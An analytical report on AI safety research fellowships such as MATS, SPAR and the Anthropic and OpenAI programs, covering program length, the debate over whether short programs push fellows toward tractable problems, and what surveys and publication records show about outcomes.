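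SPAR saves time by having mentors bring the projects. According to its call for mentors, participants apply to projects from a public list and then help the mentor. They therefore choose a project before doing any experiments, without the trial week that the Anthropic stream offers. They have many projects to choose from, but SPAR warns that popular ones fill up fast.

Part-time work has one advantage for exploration when experiments are slow. A three-day run takes up much of a full-time fellow's week, while someone who works on Saturdays can start it one weekend and read the results the next. But they see only about 13 rounds of results in the whole program, unless they can run several experiments at once.

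The expected outputs are quite formal for so little work. Besides the two compulsory reports, the program ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organizations attend. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* also mentions options for extending a project. If the midterm report is due after six or seven weeks, a participant working five hours a week will have done only about 30 hours of work by then. That may be enough for someone assisting on a mentor's existing project to report something useful, but probably not for someone starting an open-ended question alone.

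Anthropic has shortened its fellowship and broadened the output it expects. The pilot, announced for 10 to 15 fellows, offered six months and aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months with a possible extension and described the goal as a public output, such as a paper submission. A dataset or software tool could therefore also count, but every fellow is still expected to produce something public.

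Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, or about 17 weeks, which leaves 13 to 15 weeks for research after two to four weeks of writing. The original six months would have left 22 to 24 weeks. Anthropic's fellows still have about five more weeks for research than MATS fellows who try to finish a paper in a 12-week term. They are matched with a project and a mentor, and their work has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. They have about $15,000 a month for computing. Because they mostly use open models and public interfaces, few have to wait for access to internal systems before running a first test.

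Anthropic looks for fellowship applicants who can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. Perez, one of the potential mentors, wants similar qualities in a collaborator. The fellowship can also lead to a job, and Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may show they would fit in at the company. This gives fellows another reason to finish something their mentors can judge, although a mentor who sees the work every week can also recognize good exploration.

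OpenAI's pilot fellowship is even longer, at 21 weeks. OpenAI says the fellowship supports independent research by people outside the company in priority areas such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents.

| Program | Length | Who chooses the project | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Depends on the stream | Research plan, then a poster or talk |
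| SPAR | About 13 weeks at 5 to 20 hours a week | Mentors propose and participants apply | Midterm and final reports (2025 terms) |
| Anthropic | Four months, with a possible extension | Mentors propose and fellows help shape | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI | 21 weeks | Research must fit OpenAI's priority areas | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

The lab fellowships last longer than MATS's main phase and ask for more at the end, but many MATS mentors have their own expectations. Nanda's fellows, for example, work in pairs to write a paper, and he reports that they typically publish at least one at a leading machine-learning conference. Some MATS fellows therefore face more pressure to finish a paper than the formal requirements alone would create.

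### The MATS Residency

The Residency that MATS announced in August 2026 lasts 6 to 24 months, depending on the track. The Bridge track is for experienced people, such as machine-learning professors, who are moving into AI safety from other fields. The Anchor track offers a two-year post as a staff researcher, and the Incubation track is for people starting a new research agenda or organization.

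MATS designed the Residency so that people can take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". A short program can't easily allow such risks. The ambitious project in the previous section's example produced nothing before week 24, which is too late for a 12-week term but just within the shortest Residency. In a two-year post, a researcher could spend six months exploring a question, abandon it and still have 18 months for another.

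However, few of the people who might feel pressed for time in the main program can use it. MATS wants applicants who already have a substantial body of work, and says the Bridge track isn't for people new to research. MATS will take up to 30 Residents a year, compared with 120 fellows in the summer 2026 cohort alone. A recent fellow with strong work might qualify, but someone on a first project would normally have to rely on the extension.

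MATS also promises that every Resident will leave with "a substantial body of reviewable work", so a Resident who explores for a year has to record the work in a form that other people can assess. A failed project can qualify, because a careful account of why an approach didn't work is reviewable. The work doesn't necessarily have to be published, since MATS welcomes applicants whose best work is confidential or unpublished.

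The first Residents will start in early 2027, after MATS makes its final offers in late December. Each will agree with MATS on an individual plan that includes a schedule of research blocks and the track's requirements. Much will depend on how MATS treats a Resident who ends a block with good reasons for dropping the original question but no result to replace it.

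## The argument that programs favor tractable problems, and the replies

Some alignment researchers think the problems that yield visible progress within months are mostly the wrong ones, so a fellow who needs something to present by week 10 is unlikely to be working on an important problem. They criticize the whole field for favoring problems that yield quick progress, and they see programs such as MATS as one place where this starts.

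### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who has mentored at MATS, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", or working on a problem because it is easy when something else is more likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

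Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or a similar program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. After a few months, Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but Bob feels productive and funders can see his output, so he stays.

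Selection can shift a field toward easier problems even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 fellows choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and that 10% of the first group and 70% of the second have visible results by the end of the program. If only people with results continue, 5 remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50% to 12.5% in one round. Wentworth points out that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

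He also thinks individuals avoid hard problems. His third character, Carol, realizes while studying ELK that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether any method could work without accurate feedback, doesn't see where to start, and returns to an easier question. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term models, which can then solve the rest. De-risking does little to prevent this, because someone who only lists ideas they can test this week may never write down Carol's question.

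Wentworth blames recruitment and doesn't recommend longer programs. He says the university effective altruism clubs that programs recruit through attract fairly ordinary science and engineering students, and he wants people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. He has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, another six months at MATS would help few fellows with the hardest problems. Alice also needed only a few months to discover that she was stuck, which is what advice on de-risking is supposed to achieve.

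A later reviewer of the post said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. According to MATS, 28% of its winter 2023–24 fellows had a PhD or were studying for one. Wentworth would probably discount many of these PhDs, since he thinks those in most other technical fields, including machine learning, provide less general technical skill than a physics PhD.

### Training for the field as it is

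A separate criticism concerns how MATS decides what to teach. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other experts, was meant to help MATS keep meeting the needs of safety teams. The paper describes three types of people: Connectors, who create new research agendas; Iterators, who develop existing agendas through experiments; and Amplifiers, who help teams grow.

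One critic replied that this is the wrong goal for anyone who doubts that the field is heading in a good direction. The critic saw little reason to expect a good direction, because people understand the problem poorly, a lot of money is at stake, and real progress is hard to recognize. Problems with tight empirical feedback loops attract researchers, so they are seldom neglected. Quick, visible work makes an area look productive, which brings in more funding and people.

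The critic imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, grants and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and most researchers would probably call it the most promising area. A program that trained people to meet this demand would make the imbalance worse, even if agent foundations were more important.

Nanda and Perez advise looking for short feedback loops, which help a beginner learn faster. The argument is consistent with that advice, because a field can still concentrate too heavily on some problems if every beginner uses the same criterion to pick a topic.

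One of the survey's authors argued that job openings, especially at small safety organizations, and grantmakers' preferences are a decent guide to what the field lacks. That is reasonable only if employers and funders know roughly what the field should look like, which the critic doubts. MATS also said the survey was meant to expose a shortage: talented newcomers who want to do theoretical work have few mentors, jobs or grants available, and people take a long time to become good Connectors.

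### What the argument depends on

The argument that programs favor the wrong problems has four premises: newcomers need visible results, these come faster on easy problems, the easy problems aren't the ones that matter, and programs make newcomers more likely to choose easy problems. The first and last premises are empirical.

Some evidence supports the first. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that attending the program often isn't enough without "a great deliverable" from it. But employers may care more about who vouches for a candidate. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they said they learned more from working with someone directly, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from publications.

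A mentor could therefore help someone like Alice stay in the field. In the example of 100 fellows, if endorsements let half of those without results continue, about 39% of the people who remain would be working on hard problems, instead of 12.5%. This requires mentors to value a well-understood failure and employers to believe the mentors.

The second premise is true almost by definition if "easy" means quick to make progress on, but it is less useful in practice because researchers often can't tell which problems are easy until they try them.

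Testing the last premise would require knowing what fellows would have done without the program. They might have taken a grant or a job that demanded results just as quickly. In Wentworth's story, Alice and Bob could equally have received short grants, so what happens to them doesn't depend on MATS specifically.

Whether the third premise holds depends on one's view of alignment. Wentworth takes it as given and refers readers to other essays, because he thinks a full defense would run to hundreds of pages. Bob's work is useful if researchers can improve today's methods step by step until AI systems are safe enough to help with the rest, but his toy results may not apply if the worst failures appear only in systems that can deceive their overseers. The reviewer who objected to Wentworth's account of MATS fellows accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but argued that much of what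 Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritizing tractable problems.

### Kidd's reply

Kidd thinks Wentworth is far too confident that work on ELK and debate is hopeless or irrelevant. He says he would drop both topics from MATS's portfolio if he were convinced that theory showed they couldn't work, but he thinks the usual objections show only that a method might fail in the worst case. He compares this to the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve every case, but fast methods exist for some restricted versions.

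He therefore argues that the researcher who flinches is the one who gives up on ELK because of a theoretical objection, stopping at the first apparent hurdle. He cites two papers that he thinks would not exist if the researchers had given up this way. In one, Stephen Casper and colleagues made models more robust against persistent harmful behavior. In the other, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

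Kidd argues that good science doesn't have to "begin with the entire end in mind". Exploratory experiments sometimes succeed where a theoretical argument that seemed sound predicted failure, and new directions often emerge while people are working on old ones. He wants new researchers to learn the criticisms of an idea and then test it anyway. He thinks the skill alignment most lacks is turning a theoretical proposal, and the objections to it, into experiments on advanced language models. He praises Wentworth's MATS workshops, where one person proposes a solution and others look for ways to break it, for teaching the theoretical half of this skill.

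Kidd doesn't expect one elegant solution. He hopes that a mixture of imperfect methods will be enough to build an "alignment MVP", a minimum viable AI system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up AI capabilities. He also supports research into how this plan could fail, because he doesn't want to rely on it completely. He agrees that the field needs new paradigms, but expects them to come mainly from ideas in other disciplines, such as economics and evolutionary biology, and less from the raw talent of physicists.

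The two papers support Kidd's claim that people can make progress on parts of these problems, but they don't settle the disagreement, because both measured success against answers or behavior that researchers could check. Wentworth could accept every result and still say that the papers leave out Carol's case, in which the failure is undetectable.

### How MATS spreads its bets

MATS hedges instead of trying to decide which side is right. Its retrospective on winter 2023–24 describes the aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some can succeed if others fail. When it chose mentors for that cohort, MATS considered how much it expected their work to reduce catastrophic risk and the work's "exploration value", including whether it could start a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one. MATS also considered how each choice would affect the field, because it recognized that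 with about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it could steer the field by accident.

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for 80. Twelve outside advisors, including Nanda and Perez, rated applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more. It then accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors, only one of whom worked on agent foundations, were biased.

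| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 22% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 13% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 23% |

"Agency" covers both agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems, so it is broader than the theoretical work Wentworth has in mind. Its acceptance rate was close to the overall 44%. The advisors don't seem to have simply favored their own fields, since half of them worked on interpretability, which had the lowest acceptance rate.

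The low rate for interpretability is consistent with a deliberate reduction. Kidd reported that it made up 44% of fellows' research in winter 2023–24 and planned to reduce it to 35% the following summer. By winter 2024–25 it was 23%. One fellow from the earlier cohort had worried that MATS was sending strong engineers into interpretability without teaching them to judge whether it was useful, and had a higher opinion of the program after the change. MATS can evidently reduce a topic's share when it becomes too dominant. But over the same period oversight and control, another largely empirical area, grew from 17% to 31%, which offset much of the decline.

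In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund with a few moonshots in its portfolio. An index fund usually buys more of whatever is already large, which is close to what the critic of the hiring survey feared. MATS departs from this pattern when it accepts lower-rated mentors for variety. It has limited freedom to do so because the number of fellows it can support depends on funding, and funders' enthusiasm depends partly on who the mentors are.

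Kidd defends putting most people on the central bets because "they will yield demonstrable results", though he thinks it would be bad if everyone worked on them. He would advise a strong Iterator against dropping everything to invent a new paradigm. He expects most new ideas to come from experienced researchers, who can develop them with help from MATS fellows.

### From theory to experiments

In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that growing the field would increase its total impact even if the average researcher became weaker. This started an argument about whether MATS fellows had already become weaker. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought they had, and claimed that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, citing better coding scores, higher mentor ratings, and an acceptance rate that fell from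 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

Habryka answered that the acceptance rate would also be low if more people were applying for the sake of their careers, and that ratings could have risen because more mentors now want only machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted this explanation of the ratings but thought the change was good. He suggested that Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. Someone who was a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 found some truth in Habryka's claim, but thought most fellows were very concerned about the risk.

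The shift in mentors explains the growth of empirical work better than program length. MATS has lengthened its main phase and its extension since 2023, while the research became more empirical. If short terms were causing the change, longer ones should have slowed it. One commenter counted six mentors working on the theory of agency in an early cohort and two in a recent one, even though MATS had far fewer mentors in total at first. The remaining theory streams run for the same term as the other streams.

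The shift has other plausible causes. Language models have become much better subjects for experiments, and some mentors work for companies that build them. In the same debate, one person argued that senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that good research requires more complicated engineering than before. Another replied that senior researchers were already publishing long lists of untried ideas three years earlier.

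Program length could still affect every cohort without causing the trend, if mentors keep their slower projects for people who will stay longer. Comparing the projects a mentor offers to MATS fellows with those the same mentor gives to permanent staff or PhD students would help test this. If the two lists looked alike, the mentor's agenda would be the better explanation.

### Complaints about shallow projects

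Program length is more relevant to how deeply fellows study a topic. In the 2025 debate, one MATS mentor said that a large majority of projects at a recent poster session seemed to have prioritized fairly shallow investigations. The mentor accepted that few people can finish deep scientific work in three months, but saw few projects even heading toward it. This was a quick impression, and posters are a poor place to look for unfinished thinking. The mentor was also looking for attempts to understand how intelligence works, which many streams don't set out to do.

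The same mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from legible projects, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. For the next cohort, the mentor had therefore chosen people who seemed happy to think for the whole term without much pressure to produce anything. The mentor had spent a three-month internship this way in 2017, which led to a few blog posts and, perhaps, a lasting habit of thinking more deeply about AI safety.

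Such places seem hard to find. One applicant without a technical background wanted to do exploratory work, which meant thinking, writing and hearing objections until a thesis emerged, but found that most mentors, who had already finished exploring, wanted to test very specific hypotheses.

MATS staff have also acknowledged the time pressure. When someone suggested in 2024 that fellows should learn to write their own progress reports for mentors, a staff member was reluctant to spend much time on this during the main phase because fellows were already "incredibly time crunched". Kidd has said that reading groups on AI strategy attracted little interest, and one commenter suspected this was because fellows were competing for extensions.

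### Whether MATS trains staff for the labs

When MATS asked fellows in winter 2023–24 which organizations they wanted at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One critic, who works in AI policy, doubted that these were the best places for most fellows and asked whether MATS should be training people for such popular employers. MATS replied that most of the cohort worked on topics for which the labs had world-leading teams. The critic pointed out that MATS partly determines the cohort's interests, because it chooses both the mentors and the fellows.

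Nanda, who noted his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the labs' safety teams. He considers it extremely important that whoever builds AGI has an excellent alignment team. He also notes that some research requires access to the most advanced models, and he thinks these teams are good places for inexperienced researchers to learn engineering.

Wentworth worries that labs also select ideas. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Of two respected theories, one implies that racing is incompatible with safety and the other can be stretched to permit it, so the company adopts the second. If mentors then come from that company, fellows learn the theory that suited it. The range of MATS's mentors limits how far this could apply there.

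Habryka also argued that large organizations need many people who can carry out existing plans, so a program that supplies those organizations will face pressure to produce good staff and fewer leaders. Kidd agreed that many mentors care mainly about research execution. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to think fellows can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

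### What critics and organizers agree on

Critics and organizers both think employers' current demand is a poor guide to the field's long-term needs. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, but it concluded that training people to set new agendas might be more valuable for the field. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS presents these findings as impressions from interviews, and it has not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 survey were.

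Employers also told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only executes well under close supervision. They want to observe candidates for longer, which could favor fellows who find their own questions. But some proposed four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let employers screen four or five times as many people. A fellow in such a trial would have even more reason to choose a quick project.

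MATS and the critic of the hiring survey disagree more about who should correct the imbalance. The critic thinks MATS should use its influence to persuade funders to support neglected work. MATS has encouraged people who dislike the current situation to mentor, publish concrete agendas, found organizations and lobby funders themselves.

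## What surveys and cohort records show

MATS has published more survey data than most programs. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before MATS lengthened the extension and before fellows could leave much of their coding to AI agents, so the older figures don't describe the current program.

| Who answered | When | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 fellows | End of the main phase | 56 of 63 | 89% |
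| Spring 2024 extension fellows | End of the extension | 16 of 36 | 44% |
| Spring 2024 extension fellows | About five months later | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| Alumni of the first four programs | Early to mid 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 46% |

### Self-rated research taste

MATS asked fellows to rate their research taste from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the winter 2023–24 program. The scale mostly described how well someone explores. Fellows at 3 were often unsure when to drop a direction. Those at 5 could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction, and those at 8 could typically find and pursue good directions alone. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, a little less than half the distance from 5 to 8. Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and knowledge of the field (1.93), and a slightly smaller gain in theory of change (1.25).

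It's hard to know how much of this to credit to the program. Fellows couldn't see their first answers when they gave their second, and some ratings fell, perhaps because people had learned how much they didn't know. Mentors rated taste only once, halfway through, at an average of 7.2, so their ratings can't show growth. Some fellows would also have improved without the program. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one.

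Self-reports of this kind can also be inconsistent. MATS asked fellows two questions, which it considers functionally similar, about their meetings with a research manager. The median estimate was that the meetings had increased what fellows accomplished by 10%. The median estimate of productive hours gained was 10, which is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks.

The written comments give a better idea of what fellows learned. After summer 2023, one fellow told Rocket and colleagues that they had become more skeptical of their own hypotheses and better at finding the most efficient way to disprove them. Another said that fellows spent all day telling each other which approaches would fail, and guessed that this helped them iterate on research three times as fast. Both comments describe practices very close to what Perez and Steinhardt recommend, though in the second the feedback came from other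 fellows rather than a mentor.

Mentors didn't always help with exploration. One winter fellow had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow liked the freedom to explore but would have preferred the mentor to be more involved. Another fellow, whose mentor wanted to code rather than discuss the larger question, felt mostly alone in choosing a direction. MATS selected these comments, so they don't show how common such cases are.

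### Grades and publication records

Ten MATS alumni graded the winter research plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for planned activities and outputs. The median plan scored 76 out of 100. An exploratory plan would probably lose points mainly in the last category.

Symposium talks scored 86 out of 100, which MATS calls the median in its summary and the average later on. Each talk received an average of 15 evaluations, and the graders included other fellows and MATS staff. In summer 2023, plans averaged 74 and talks averaged 86. A friendly audience may partly explain the higher grades for talks.

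The plan may also have mattered less to fellows than the rules suggest. Rocket and colleagues found that some fellows neglected it because they didn't want an extension or already had funding, and that some mentors told fellows to put research first. Others found it a burden, including one graduate of an early cohort who complained that the proposal and talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

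At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. That share had fallen during the program, whereas in summer 2023 it had risen, to 75%. MATS inferred that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable work, while the summer fellows had more often changed direction or pursued work that couldn't be published. Its staff had the same impression.

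This is the most direct sign in MATS's reports that fellows were adapting their projects to what they could publish. Repeated pivoting can be either a failure to commit or good exploration, and MATS's inference doesn't distinguish between them. Time pressure alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since the fellows who apparently pivoted more had eight weeks for research, while those who focused on publication had ten.

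Several other things changed between the two cohorts. MATS introduced research managers and tested some applicants' coding, and 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the summer fellows may have worried more about publications because they had learned what employers want. So the change in one survey answer is weak evidence about how fellows chose projects.

### Why extension fellows wanted more time

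Thirty-six winter fellows continued into an extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. MATS surveyed 16 of them near the end, and surveyed or interviewed 18 about five months later. Most of the 16 worked at the London office, so the first survey missed many of the remote fellows, who made up almost half the group.

Almost all participants who stayed for the extension said they did so because they were excited to continue their research. They generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main phase and were far from having strong results to publish. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced legible work.

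Fellows often described the main phase as a "melting pot of ideas", where they learned about the field and started projects. They used the extension to finish experiments and write papers, and most liked this move from exploring to carrying out a plan. But one fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension partly because it left more time to explore independently.

About 75% of extension fellows published their research as a paper, post or codebase. MATS gives conflicting figures for how many passed peer review. According to its report's summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the fellows. According to a later section, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. It is therefore unclear whether most extension fellows got a paper through peer review.

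These answers more directly support the complaint that ten weeks is too short to finish a project than the complaint that short programs bias people toward quick ones. If most fellows had picked projects that fit into ten weeks, many would have had results by the end, but they seem to have started projects that needed several more months. Far fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda. MATS thought this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected more than a ten-week program could produce.

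Rocket and colleagues wrote in 2023 that MATS expected fellows to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, during the extension. A fellow without a paper in week 10 was therefore roughly on schedule.

However, the surveys leave out the people most likely to have chosen quick projects. Someone who finished a small project in ten weeks had less reason to apply for an extension, and 13 of the 63 winter fellows didn't apply. Fellows who hoped for an extension could also have favored quicker projects, choosing one that would take six months over one that would take two years. Neither survey included a question about which projects fellows had considered and rejected.

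The submission deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was May 22, about seven weeks into the extension and 19 weeks after the main phase began. Deadlines like this shaped what fellows worked on. MATS thought many fellows needed help making steady progress, so it considered adding soft milestones that matched conference deadlines. About a third of fellows said their output had fallen short of their goals, about a third said it had met them, and about a third said it had exceeded them.

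### What earlier alumni published

In a separate survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, MATS found that 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or after the program. Because 54% of alumni didn't respond, the share among all alumni could be from 31%, if no nonrespondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably between these extremes, but alumni who had published may have been more likely to respond.

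The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% of respondents had written. A post is much easier to publish than a conference paper, and it suits exploratory work because it can describe an odd observation without fully explaining it. Fellows probably feel less pressure when choosing projects if their program accepts posts than if it expects papers. Fellows still worried about their publication records, so many may have felt that posts weren't enough for the jobs they wanted.

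Seventy-eight percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the effect look stronger, since "possibly" is a weak claim. Some respondents said MATS had sped up their publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

MATS has since published mostly totals, such as the paper count on its website. In January 2026, it reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. These figures could come from a program that taught careful exploration or from one that pushed everyone toward quick papers.

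### An unsigned analysis of later cohorts

A set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026 gives more detailed figures for later cohorts. The analyses have no listed author and aren't on MATS's website, but MATS (2026) is the likely source because they appear to use internal records of applications, mentor ratings and research-plan grades. The set also appears to include the comparison between MATS's research-taste test and its main applicant score.

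Two notes give further reasons for caution, besides the missing name. One describes the summer 2026 cohort as having just started, although it began in June. The other mentions saving a data problem to "project memory", which suggests that an AI agent did some of the work.

The set also includes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni who chose to take part. According to the written summary, alumni credited MATS with improving their skills less often than with giving them connections and a stronger résumé. But in the accompanying table, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by résumés with 30 and connections with 24. These figures shouldn't be the only basis for any conclusion until MATS confirms or corrects them.

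The most relevant analysis, MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compares fellows' research-plan grades with their mentor ratings (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the plan). It uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and so doesn't treat a 10-point gap between plans as equal to any particular gap in mentor ratings. The correlation is 1 if grades and ratings put fellows in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 if fellows with higher grades tend to get neither higher nor lower ratings.

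| Cohort | Fellows | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval | How often the better plan belongs to the higher-rated fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 72 | 0.23 | 0 to 0.44 | 58% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 | 54% |
| Early 2026 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.27 | 52% |

The last column gives a rough sense of scale, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If someone picked two fellows at random from the winter 2024–25 cohort and guessed that the one with the better plan had the higher mentor rating, they would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

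With 70 to 100 people, chance moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, and often by more. The decline from 0.23 to 0.06 could easily be noise, since a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the true correlation had stayed the same. MATS also changed the grading criteria between cohorts. The three results average about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25, so a strong relationship looks unlikely, but a weak one is quite plausible.

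Selection can also reduce a correlation. MATS admits only a small share of applicants, so fellows differ less from one another than applicants do. Suppose plan grades would correlate at 0.40 with mentor ratings if every applicant took part, and fellows vary half as much as applicants in their ability to write a plan. Under the usual assumptions, the correlation among fellows would then be about 0.21. MATS uses plan grades to choose which fellows get an extension, so the correlation among fellows is the relevant one for that decision.

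Mentor ratings are hard to compare because, as Rocket and colleagues pointed out, each mentor has different standards. If a strict mentor gives their best fellow a 7 and a generous one gives their weakest an 8, a ranking of the whole cohort partly reflects how generous the mentors are. The ratings in the 2026 analysis average four scores: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. None of them is specifically for research taste. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from MATS, finds that one overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, so mentors mostly seem to record a general impression.

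The weak correlation between plan reviewers' and mentors' scores may arise because reviewers reward fellows who can promise definite outputs, while mentors also notice good exploration that hasn't yet produced results. Both scores could also just be noisy, or the reviewers could be right and the mentors wrong about some fellows. Telling these explanations apart would require looking at the plans on which reviewers and mentors disagreed most.

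Plan grades were no better at predicting publication. Their correlation with whether a fellow had published was 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 in the three cohorts. The last figure is very weak evidence, because fellows in that cohort had started only about four months earlier and few had published anything. The earlier two suggest that a good plan grade is a poor predictor of a paper. The plans may still influence projects. If the requirement pushed every fellow equally toward publishable work, all of them might publish more, and the correlation could still be zero.

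### Publication with and without an extension

*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another MATS analysis, also counts how many fellows published at least one paper. It lists fellows who took part in the extension separately from those who did only the main phase.

| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
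| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Over the four cohorts, 75% of extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of the others, and extension fellows had the higher rate in every cohort. This is the closest thing MATS has to a comparison between shorter and longer programs. The difference fits the 2024 fellows' complaint that they needed more time to finish.

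But MATS chose extension fellows partly because their projects looked promising. In summer 2024, 57 of the 75 fellows published something. MATS could have gotten the same numbers by picking the 33 people most likely to publish, even if the extra months made no difference. Some fellows also turned down or never sought an extension because they had a job or a PhD to go to, and they may have published less for that reason.

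The table also can't show whether the extension made projects more ambitious. Extension fellows in summer 2024 had a median of three papers, compared with one for the others, but three papers could come from one long project or three quick ones. Citation counts don't help much, because the fellows' papers vary widely in age and citation rates differ between fields.

### The audit of 17 programs

Other programs have published even less about their outcomes. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, SPAR, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. The specialist used AI to find each program's claims and then checked the figures by hand.

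| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Programs that reported what participants would have done otherwise relied on asking the participants. MATS was among the more open programs, but the auditor noted that 30% of its surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered alignment research anyway, so a high share of alumni in the field may reflect whom MATS admits more than what it teaches.

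The auditor proposed using old application scores to estimate a program's effect with a regression discontinuity design. In a program that admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 71 could attend. If the share working in AI safety rises gradually with the score and then jumps at 70, the jump is an estimate of the program's effect. The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the second would be publications. Researchers could find much of this information online without another survey.

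This would be difficult at MATS because mentors make the final choices, so there isn't one cutoff. Cohorts are also small, so the auditor suggested combining several programs or, failing that, comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. If around 60% of each group would normally be working in AI safety 18 months later, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 21 percentage points, but would often miss a difference of 10. Admitting people from the waiting list later would complicate the comparison.

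Some readers suggested a lottery among applicants of similar quality, which would give cleaner evidence. Kidd, the MATS co-director, objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also thought that weaker choices could be harmful if AGI is only a few years away, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that a study of past applicants wouldn't affect anyone's admission. Kidd's concerns count more against a lottery than against such a study.

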